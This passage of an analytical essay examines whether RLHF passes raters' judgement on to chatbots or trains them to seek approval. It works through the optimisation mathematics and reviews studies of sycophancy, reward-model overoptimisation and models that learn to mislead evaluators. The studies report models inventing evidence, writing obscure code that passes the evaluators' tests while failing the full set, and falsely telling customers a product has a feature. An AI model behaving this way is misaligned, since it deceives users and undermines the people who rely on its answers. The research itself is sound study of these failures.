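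Taken literally, this is wrong. When a rater checks a clock and marks down the answer about Tokyo, its falsity affects the rating, and InstructGPT's raters had instructions to value truthfulness. A more careful version, that the truth makes no further difference once the ratings are fixed, is correct for any signal made up only of ratings. But the same is true of the home-made thermometer. Once the reference readings are fixed, the temperature has no further effect on where the marks go. The thermometer's maker still cared about temperature, since she chose an accurate instrument to copy from.

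So it matters why developers collected the approval. A company that picks raters for their knowledge and gives them time to check facts is rather like the thermometer's maker. A company that trains on whatever keeps customers happy is more like the company in Klenk's example, with its automated web-design test.

Liang and colleagues turn Frankfurt's idea into a measure of a model's behaviour, which they call the Bullshit Index. For a set of statements, they record the probability *p* that the model gives to each statement being true, which they treat as its belief, and whether the model claims the statement is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). The index is

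BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims. If the model's claims follow its beliefs, the correlation is close to 1 and the index close to 0. A consistent liar would also have an index close to 0, because its correlation would be close to −1. An index near 1 means that what the model claims has little to do with what it "believes". This fits Frankfurt's point that liars have to keep the truth in view. When Liang and colleagues trained a model on user satisfaction in a simulated shop, its positive claims about features it had no information on rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent of cases, and they attribute the change to a loss of commitment to reporting the truth more than to confusion about it.

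A high index is evidence about what a model does, but it can't settle what the model's training selected for. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses selection more directly. It defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. The ibuprofen answer could earn a high reward because the rater recognises the kidney risk, or because an authoritative tone impresses her. Carroll and colleagues conclude that RLHF probably gives a system an incentive to win raters' approval in whatever way works, including manipulation, unless something limits how it may behave.

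Supporters of the inheritance view can accept even this, because giving well-supported answers is one way to win approval. An incentive to win approval by any means favours bad answers only when they win it more easily than good ones. Carroll and colleagues add that the incentive to influence people depends on how easily a system can do so. A system whose answers hardly affect its raters has little to gain by trying to change their minds.

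### Why raters prefer worse answers

Raters can prefer the worse-supported answer because they are in a hurry, share a mistaken belief, reward an answer's style, or can't see the evidence.

Even a rater with excellent judgement can't apply it to evidence she can't see. The people who watch footage of a fake diamond are in this position. So were the users in the simulated shop of Liang and colleagues, who could directly see only the prices, while the assistant had information about some or all of the products' features. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a long contract she hasn't read can tell whether the summary is clear, but not whether it leaves out the penalty clause.

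Errors that raters share are worse for the inheritance view than errors they make individually, because shared errors don't cancel out. If most people assume that any painkiller sold without a prescription is safe with other medicines, hiring more raters from the same population will only make the mistaken preference more consistent. DeVilling reports that GPT-4 and similar models confidently gave wrong answers to many questions in TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. But that doesn't show that raters taught them the errors, since such misconceptions are also common in pretraining text.

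Raters may also reward an answer's tone. Carroll and colleagues suggest this might explain why language models often sound authoritative even when they are wrong. DeVilling claims that raters prefer confident answers and penalise "I don't know", and cites a 2023 comparison by Ayers and colleagues in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' answers on quality and empathy. That study did not assess accuracy independently, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot's answers were better or worse supported. DeVilling's general worry is still reasonable, because every answer has a tone and so every prompt gives the reward model evidence about tone. The reward model could learn to favour confidence from questions where confident answers were mostly correct, and then give a high score to a confident answer that is wrong.

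A hurried rater has the evidence and knows enough to judge it, but doesn't use what she knows. If she has two minutes to compare two long answers about painkillers, she may read only the opening of each before choosing. Some of her mistakes will be random and will cancel out across raters. The rest will come from relying on length or layout, as Petty and Cacioppo's students did when they had nothing at stake, so her ratings will often reward manner. Unlike a rater who believes the myth about lisinopril, she would correct many of her mistakes if she had another ten minutes.

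### Pupils also learn from approval

One reply to the divergence argument is that steps 1 to 3 also apply to a child who learns long division partly from ticks and crosses. A tick doesn't record why the teacher gave it, and a tired teacher may tick a wrong answer because the working looks neat. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that a child who can divide has only learned to please teachers and gets the sums right as a by-product. If steps 1 to 3 are true of the child and step 4 is false, then step 4 doesn't follow from them.

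A defender of the divergence view can answer that the child learns from more than her teacher's ticks. Her teacher explains the method, she can check a result by multiplying back, and a wrong answer will cause trouble when she shares out money with her brother. These corrections don't depend on approval. Where they are missing, children do inherit their teachers' errors. A child will probably find out that 7 × 8 isn't 54 even if her teacher ticks it, but she may well believe the wrong date for a minor battle all her life. In the counterfactual test, changing the teacher's errors would change what the child believes about history more than it would change her arithmetic.

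Chatbots also have other sources of correction, including the explanations in their pretraining text and rewards from programs that check answers in mathematics and coding. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that worked examples in a prompt can temporarily give a model a task whose standard of success depends on the world. The comparison with pupils therefore shows that step 4 fails as a general inference, because a learner can be trained on approval and still track reasons directly. But on this account the learner tracks reasons because of the other corrections, and there may be few of them for advice about painkillers. A pupil who knows what her teacher thinks of a poem, and privately disagrees, may still write the essay that will get the better mark. She has learned something about poetry, but on this question her essay tells the teacher what he already believes, as the human simulator's answers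 would.

### Training finds only some of the gaps

A second reply is that training does follow approval, but not in every case where approval and reasons differ. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may fail to act on an incentive because of limited data, insufficient training, low capacity or a local optimum, meaning a strategy that no small change would improve.

Training can't directly reinforce a misleading answer that the policy never writes, however much raters would have liked it. Raters' mistaken belief about a rare drug may never matter if none of the training prompts mention the drug. Even if some do, the mistake matters only if it affects the reward model's scores. The gaps between approval and reasons that training exploits are therefore likely to be those that come up often, that the reward model has picked up, and that the policy can reach by small changes to what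 it already writes. A preference for confident answers meets all these conditions, whereas an obscure error about drug interactions may meet none.

This limits the divergence view, and "wherever" is too strong. More accurately, training follows approval over reasons only in the cases it finds where the two differ. How many it finds depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. There are mathematical results on when that pressure widens the gap between approval and reasons.

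However, the reply supports the inheritance view less than it might seem to, because limited data and insufficient training also prevent a model from learning its raters' good judgement. Suppose misinformed raters give a model a little training and it still warns the man about his kidneys. The warning comes from the pharmacology in its pretraining text, not from the raters. The limits may also weaken as models improve, since a more capable model can write a wider range of persuasive answers. Christiano and colleagues are concerned with systems that could eventually find plans no human judge would see through. For such systems, it is not very reassuring that current training misses many gaps between approval and reasons.

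## When selecting on approval favours better-supported answers

Optimising a model harder for approval can make its answers better or worse supported, depending on which of its possible answers win the most approval. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the conditions for each outcome in the case of sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Most of their mathematics also applies to other faults.

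### From raters' choices to a policy

Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring answer a 62 per cent chance, and a lead of 1 gives it 73 per cent. The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one answer is preferred to the other (the log-odds), so it can be calculated from comparison results. If 650 out of 1,000 comparisons favour the answers that mention a drug interaction, for instance, those answers lead by log(650/350), or about 0.62.

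The policy should then win high scores without losing what it learned earlier, so the standard objective includes a penalty for departing from the base model, the model as it was before this stage:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, base model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base model's and is zero only when they are identical. A larger β makes departures cheaper, so β measures optimisation pressure. If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the best policy would be

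new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is best, one can rewrite the objective. Its value for any policy equals (log Z)/β minus 1/β times that policy's divergence from the one in the formula. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only for the policy in the formula.

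Suppose the base model gives the man on lisinopril the soothing answer 30 per cent of the time and the warning 70 per cent, and the warning scores 1 point higher. At β = 1 the soothing answer keeps its weight of 0.3, while the warning's weight grows to 0.7 × 2.718 = 1.903. The soothing answer's share falls to 0.3/2.203, or 13.6 per cent.

### When a feature becomes commoner

Answers can have or lack a feature, such as being reassuring. The feature's new share is its average over the base model's answers after weighting each answer by exp(β × reward) and dividing by Z. Subtracting the old share leaves

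change in share = covariance of the feature with exp(β × reward) / Z

The covariance is positive when answers with the feature tend to have larger weights than answers without it. Z is always positive, so training makes a feature commoner exactly when the feature covaries with the exponential weight among the base model's own answers. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the result becomes

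change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where *p* is the feature's share under the base model, m₁ is the average weight of answers that have it and m₀ is the average weight of answers that lack it. In the ibuprofen case this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 − 2.718)/2.203, or −16.4 percentage points, which takes the soothing answer from 30 to 13.6 per cent as before.

The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the base model always shows the feature or never does, which is why training can't reinforce an answer that the policy never writes. Shapira and colleagues add that the factor is near zero when the base model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes, which effectively eliminates the amplification. That is right for moderate pressure, but strong pressure can still amplify a feature that almost never appears. If the soothing answer appears once in a thousand answers and scores 2 higher than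 the warning, then at β = 4 its odds grow by a factor of exp(8), about 2,981, and its share rises to 75 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues apply the covariance result to agreement with false beliefs, but it holds for any bounded feature. Their analysis of raters' comparisons is also about agreement, but the proofs only require that answers be divided into two groups. One can therefore replace agreement with any feature that wins approval without support from the reasons, such as unearned confidence or padding. The feature can even be "unsupported", meaning that the reasons favour a different answer. Reassurance would then count as unsupported for the man on lisinopril but not for the healthy man who wants ibuprofen for two days. This extension isn't in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, and it is harder to apply in practice, because checking whether an answer agrees with the user is fairly easy,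 whereas checking whether the reasons support it may require knowledge that raters lack.

### Weak and strong pressure

When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change in a feature's share is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

When selection pressure is weak, training on a prompt favours the better-supported answers if they score higher on average than the others. Over a set of prompts, whether training favours them overall depends on the average gap in scores, with more weight on prompts where the base model's answers are more evenly split between better- and worse-supported ones.

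Strong pressure can reverse the result, because exponential weighting then favours whichever group contains the highest-scoring answers, even if they are rare. Suppose that all the supported answers to a prompt score 0. Among the unsupported ones, 19 in 20 score −1, but one in 20 is unusually charming and scores 2. Raters prefer the supported answer in about 70 per cent of comparisons, and unsupported answers score −0.85 on average. If unsupported answers start at 30 per cent, they fall to 23.6 per cent at β = 1. At β = 2, however, the charming answers gain enough weight to raise the unsupported share to 55.1 per cent. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few very high-scoring corrections overcome a general preference for agreement.

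*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point with an example in which a base model gives each of two fairly good answers 49 per cent of the time and a poor one 2 per cent of the time. The reward is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent a spurious score that favours the poor answer. Across the base model's answers, reward tends to rise with acceptability, so a developer who checked typical answers would be satisfied. But optimisation shifts probability towards the poor answer, because it has the highest reward.

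How bad this can get depends on how often extreme errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compared reward errors with light tails, where very large errors are extremely rare, and heavy tails, where they are more common. Relaxing the KL penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily good when the tails are light, but when they are heavy, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, though they warn that future sources of reward may not. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, another measure of departure from the base model, to limit how much weight extreme answers can gain.

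### Why it is not enough that raters usually prefer the right answer

The effect of weak pressure depends on average scores, which come from raters' comparisons. Shapira and colleagues therefore ask which patterns of comparison give answers with the bad feature a higher average score than answers without it. Only comparisons between the two kinds of answer can create this difference. For each such pair drawn from the base model, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the feature, then average across pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters exactly, this average equals the difference in average score, so its sign determines whether weak pressure makes the feature more or less common.

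Supported answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose nine in ten supported answers each beat unsupported ones 60 per cent of the time, a log-odds of 0.41. The remaining tenth are so blunt that they win only 1 per cent of the time, a log-odds of −4.60. Supported answers then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak training would make unsupported answers slightly more common.

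This shows that it isn't enough for raters to usually prefer the right answer, but the effect is fragile. At β = 1 the supported answers in the example gain, because the ones raters like outweigh the blunt ones. The effect also occurs only if ordinary preferences are mild or the exceptions are extremely lopsided. If nine in ten supported answers won 90 per cent of the time, the rest would have to lose all but about one comparison in 390 million to reverse the average. The rare charming answer is a more serious problem for the inheritance view, because strong pressure increases its advantage.

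The Bradley–Terry model may also fit the raters badly. It can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three scores could produce those preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which the mixed-pair statistic is about 0.316 but the best-fitting scores give a gap of about −0.066. They also prove that the two have the same sign when the statistic is large enough compared with the model's average error in predicting the mixed comparisons.

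### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

With unlimited data the reward model learns what raters prefer on average, so careless mistakes do limited harm. Suppose informed raters would choose the warning about ibuprofen 90 per cent of the time, but everyone presses the wrong button on a random quarter of comparisons. The warning then wins 70 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). Its lead in score falls from 2.2 to 0.85 but stays positive, and developers can make up for the smaller lead by optimising more strongly for the score.

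Errors that lean the same way change the average. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters whose judgements shift under stress. If a fraction *f* of ratings are made under stress, and stress raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the recorded preference rises by f × δ. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of ratings shift by 15 percentage points, so a 50 per cent preference becomes 53 per cent. This is a lead of only 0.12 in score, but at β = 10 it multiplies the answer's odds by about 3.3. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would measure the shift more precisely without removing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and don't claim that stress has distorted any particular model's training data.

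A shared lean is different from correlation between raters. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 under common conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group. Their ratings then carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters, so it takes more ratings for random errors to cancel. The correlation doesn't change the 3-point shift from the shared lean.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that raters' shared bias towards answers that accept a prompt's false assumption will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who asks a question based on a false assumption will tend to like the answer that accepts it, whereas a separate rater may not share the assumption. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects approval from the person who wrote the prompt.

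### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. Unsupported answers start at 30 per cent of the model's answers on every prompt. On a share *c* of prompts, raters recognise that these answers are unsupported. The unsupported answers then score 1 lower than supported ones, so raters choose the supported answer 73 per cent of the time. On the remaining prompts, raters are fooled and unsupported answers score 0.5 higher, so raters choose them 62 per cent of the time.

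At β = 1, the unsupported share on the first group of prompts is

0.3 × exp(−1) / (0.3 × exp(−1) + 0.7) = 0.110 / 0.810 = 13.6%

and on the second group it is

0.3 × exp(0.5) / (0.3 × exp(0.5) + 0.7) = 0.495 / 1.195 = 41.4%

If raters detect unsupported answers on 80 per cent of prompts, the overall share is 0.8 × 13.6 + 0.2 × 41.4, or 19.2 per cent. This table gives the share for other detection rates.

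| Pressure β | Raters see through | Raters taken in | Overall, c = 0.8 | Overall, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 41.4% | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 53.8% | 15.1% | 29.6% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 76.0% | 15.8% | 38.4% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 20% | 50% |

As β grows, the share of unsupported answers approaches the share of prompts on which raters prefer them. The base model's starting share of 30 per cent no longer affects the result. Neither does the size of the gaps in score, because any lead becomes overwhelming if β is large enough. A narrow preference for the unsupported answer therefore does as much harm in the limit as a strong one.

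With c = 0.8, the unsupported share falls to a minimum of about 14.7 per cent near β = 2.6, then rises towards its limit. By that point training has removed nearly all the unsupported answers on prompts where raters see through them, so there is little left to gain there, while answers to the other prompts keep getting worse. Weak pressure helps whenever the average gap is negative, which in this example means that raters see through unsupported answers on more than a third of prompts. Unlimited pressure improves on the base model only if they do so on more than 70 per cent. Between those figures, a little training improves the answers, but a lot makes them worse than the base model's.

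This suggests that the inheritance and divergence views each describe part of the table. Training passes on raters' good judgement on some prompts and their mistakes on others, and neither effect is a by-product of the other. The divergence view gains some support at high pressure, where the model's responsiveness to reasons from pretraining no longer protects it on prompts that mislead raters.

The rule in the last row assumes that all the unsupported answers to a prompt have the same score, as they do in the example. If their scores vary, the result in the limit depends on whether the highest-scoring answer is supported. If raters reject most unsupported answers to a prompt but give the top score to the one in 20 that is charming, that prompt would belong with those where raters are taken in.

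Selection without training behaves similarly. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers from the base model and shows the user the one with the highest reward. With c = 0.8 and the same scores, the unsupported share is 17.4 per cent for N = 2, 15.8 per cent for N = 4 and 19.9 per cent for N = 16, and it also tends to 20 per cent as N grows. Shapira and colleagues prove a covariance result for this method too, with a power of each answer's rank among the base model's answers replacing the exponential weight. The result describes the selection exactly and needs no assumption about how well training works.

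The formulas also give a remedy in principle. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is log(m₁/m₀)/β wherever that is positive. In the example, the same penalty on unsupported answers is exactly 0.5 on the prompts where raters are misled, and it keeps the unsupported share there at 30 per cent. With c = 0.8 and β = 4, it reduces the overall unsupported share from 15.8 to 6.6 per cent. But applying the penalty requires identifying unsupported answers on the prompts where the raters could not. An AI judge or a classifier may be able to do this for agreement with the user, though for the kidney risk it would need to know the pharmacology.

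All these results assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons, that it can score each answer to each prompt independently, and that the policy reaches the exact optimum. A real reward model has to generalise from the comparisons it has seen. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited data, model capacity and computing power could change the predicted effects, and they tested the direction of the drift on real reward models.

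### When the reward model departs from its raters

Real reward models misjudge even their own raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy exploits such errors. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the raters, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. As they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed

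gold score = d(a − b × d)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and *a* and *b* are constants for a given reward model. The score therefore peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models and more comparisons generally raised the gold score, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons produced reward models little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues argue that simple noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, part of each gain in its score would still reflect better answers. Half of the gain would do so if the errors varied as much as quality. The gold score would rise more slowly but would not fall. They think the main cause is that optimisation leads the policy to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's rules of thumb fail on such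 answers. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but stop being better at lengths it doesn't include.

Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out raters' mistakes. The gold model's choices are correct by definition, so no prompt in the experiment can be a divergence case. The experiment therefore covers only the reward model's errors and the constructed example only the raters', but a chatbot trained on approval faces both.

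*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar relationship in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulated annotators with language models, found that random label noise was the most important factor in producing over-optimisation. The lowest noise level tested that did this was flipping 25 per cent of labels. Independent errors therefore cancel out only if there is enough data.

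Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much data that is. They prove, in a simplified model, that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the divergence from the base policy or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same law holds when the comparisons contain independent Bradley–Terry noise, and it fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Moving further from the base policy than the data can support brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Additional comparisons also bring diminishing returns. Taken literally, the law implies that doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. But the model assumes that the noise varies around each answer's true quality, so the law describes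 how fast training approaches what raters would choose without noise. It gives no reason to expect that more comparisons would correct a mistake the raters share.

The choice of answers to compare matters as well as the number of comparisons. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse an AI judge that scores typical answers correctly but overrates a few rare bad ones. If bad answers make up 1 per cent of the base model's output and the judge scores them 1 higher than good ones, they make up half of the output at β = log 99, or about 4.6. Experts who check a random 100 of the base model's answers have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no bad answer at all. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose asking experts to label the answers that optimisation is likely to favour instead, and correcting the judge before training starts. On clinical notes and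 a controlled sycophancy task, this reduced the exploitation of the judge's errors, while corrections based on typical answers did not. The method treats the experts' labels as true, so an expert who thinks the risk of taking ibuprofen with lisinopril is a myth would confirm the judge's high rating of the soothing answer.

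## What experiments show about models trained on approval

The formulas assume an ideal optimiser and a reward model with unlimited data. Several research groups have trained or optimised real models on some form of approval and then checked the answers against facts. In the best known experiment, people approved of more answers after training, although the answers were no better. A later reanalysis found that part of the experiment had used a reward model that was not given the evidence showing which answers were right.

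### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., ICLR 2025) used two tasks whose correct answers didn't depend on anyone's approval. In the reading task, the model received a question about a long story or article, averaging about 5,000 tokens, and had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34.

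The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and had first learned to imitate good examples. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with three training signals. One run on the reading task used a reward model trained on people's verdicts about answers and arguments from that task. Another used a general reward model trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better reply.

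The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the substitute rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two humans (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

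Paid evaluators then judged the answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the full passage and three minutes. The ten programming evaluators were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

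| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

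By the end of the first reading run, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Their error rate had risen by 15.6 points, but approval had risen by only 6.0. Accepting another wrong answer raises both figures, while rejecting another right answer raises errors and lowers approval. Since correctness stayed roughly constant, the trained model's arguments must have led the evaluators to reject more right answers as well as accept more wrong ones.

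Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The error rate rose for 71, 76 and 90 per cent of the individual evaluators in the three runs, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. The evaluators also didn't put in less effort. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Those judging reading answers used their full three minutes in both conditions. But a 5,000-token passage is perhaps 3,700 words, which takes an adult about a quarter of an hour to read, so they could check only a fraction of it.

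The researchers also found that the reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the inventions were often irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the inventions more convincing. In one case, the trained model used invented economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

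One pair of programs shows the effect of training especially clearly. The program from before training passed 58.3 per cent of the problem's tests, but it failed the first test an evaluator wrote, and its neat structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. Its code was so tangled that the evaluator couldn't follow the logic and had to rely on those tests. The trained model had never seen the evaluators' tests, but they resembled the easy tests it had been rewarded for passing.

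Wen and colleagues then tried a detector built for a different kind of bad behaviour. It reads a model's internal activations, and it had almost perfectly identified the faulty programs of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write vulnerable code when a trigger appears in the prompt. On the approval-trained model it did little better than chance, even after the researchers improved it. The detector may just be poor. But the result would also make sense if the approval-trained model, unlike the sleeper agent, had no internal state that marked its bad programs as bad, which would make it closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than to his liar.

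### What the reward model could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-ran the original experiment's code, intending to extend the experiment to AI feedback. For the reading task with the general reward model, they reproduced the main pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time, which a model working out its answers from the stories would not do. Even the starting model in the published code chose B in 88.5 per cent of cases.

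The code turned out to cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. The answer was no in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the model's argument.

The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, but the policy could earn a higher score by arguing more convincingly for whichever answer it gave.

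This bears directly on the inheritance view. If someone rewrote a story so that the other answer became correct, but left the question, the options and the argument alone, the reward model in the original setup would return the same score, because none of its inputs had changed. On any question that only the story can settle, its scores can't vary with the reasons. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model may have judged well. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the study that produced those verdicts had help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations really appeared in the text. But any sensitivity to reasons the judges had was lost when their verdicts became training data for a reward model whose input didn't include what they had judged.

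A table in an appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw the beginning of it, so a reader could hardly have deduced the problem from this.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model, making three changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which couldn't handle texts that long, with Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the instructions, telling the policy to reason before answering instead of afterwards, and the reward model to focus on evidence and distrust quotations that didn't match the story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent over training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

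This is good evidence that preference training can make answers better supported when the training signal can depend on the reasons. The model still got more than a quarter of the two-option questions wrong, but it gained 23 points from a reward model that had no answer key.

### How much the reanalysis overturns

In their reanalysis, Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three setups, partly because each run took eight specialised processors about three days. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether people would have found the repaired model's wrong answers more convincing than before. That could have happened even as accuracy rose, since a model that argues better will probably argue better for its mistakes too.

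The researchers also changed several things at once. When they removed the full story but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking seen in the original setup did not occur. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. Either the newer model or the better instructions must have been enough to stop the reward hacking. The full story does seem to explain the improvement in accuracy, which appeared only when they restored it.

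They also define reward hacking narrowly, counting it only when the training reward goes up and true accuracy goes down. Wen and colleagues had reported a weaker effect, in which approval rose while correctness stayed roughly the same. A model that remains at chance but learns to sound more convincing would fit Wen and colleagues' description, and the test can't rule this out because it has no human evaluators.

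The programming result is better supported. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code also cut off the problem statement in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. The trained model's programs did pass the evaluators' tests while failing the full set. However, the model was trained to pass two easy tests, which the researchers chose to imitate hurried evaluators. The run therefore shows what optimising for a known weakness does, but not how often a reward model trained on real comparisons would have that weakness.

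An earlier version of the reanalysis, posted online in December 2025, included a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that a reward model that doesn't see the article simulates realistic supervision, because people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer they rate. They added that common reinforcement learning software also truncates texts, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They still regard the deception as unintended, although they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

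The reply is partly convincing, because raters often do lack the evidence, as when someone asks a chatbot to summarise a contract she hasn't read. But a rater with three minutes and the full article can look something up, which a reward model without the article can't do. The original paper also presented its setup as standard practice, so it is hard to treat the missing article as a deliberate simulation of poor supervision. The reading experiments still show that training against a reward model that lacked the evidence produced arguments that also misled people who had the evidence but too little time to use it.

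Wen and colleagues checked their training setup by training further models on correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness improved, which they took as a sign that their implementation worked. After the reanalysis, this is weaker evidence than it seemed, because a reward based on the answer key can be calculated without the story. The check shows that the optimiser worked, but not whether the reward models had suitable inputs.

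In the same check, people judged 160 of the original 250 questions again, this time with the new models' answers. In programming, they became more confident and better calibrated. In reading, the model chose the right answer more often, but its arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure. The reward had not depended on the arguments. This matters for Klenk's criterion because a training signal can make a model's conclusions follow the reasons without making the model better at showing those reasons to the reader.

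Preference training has also improved truthfulness on a larger scale. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as the original GPT-3. On tasks that supplied a source text, it invented information missing from that text in 21 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. The contractors could check these answers against the source, so their approval was at least able to respond to the evidence. However, InstructGPT was also trained to imitate human-written demonstrations, so one can't credit approval with the whole gain.

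### Customers who could see only the price

In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, the customer lacked the evidence to tell whether the model's claims were true. The models, versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, had gone through RLHF in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Liang and colleagues describe the goal of that training as immediate user satisfaction. A customer who has just heard that the cheapest phone supports 5G is likely to be pleased whether or not it does, so only a rating collected after the phone arrived could have reflected the truth.

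The researchers designed the test to make honesty conflict with pleasing the customer as sharply as possible. In each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, they took the cheapest of three products and told the assistant that the product had the feature the customer wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information about the feature. This produced 3,600 cases. The customer would be most pleased to find the feature on the cheapest product, so the assistant could either disappoint the customer honestly or encourage a mistaken purchase. A language model then classified each reply as claiming that the feature was present, claiming that it was absent, or leaving it uncertain.

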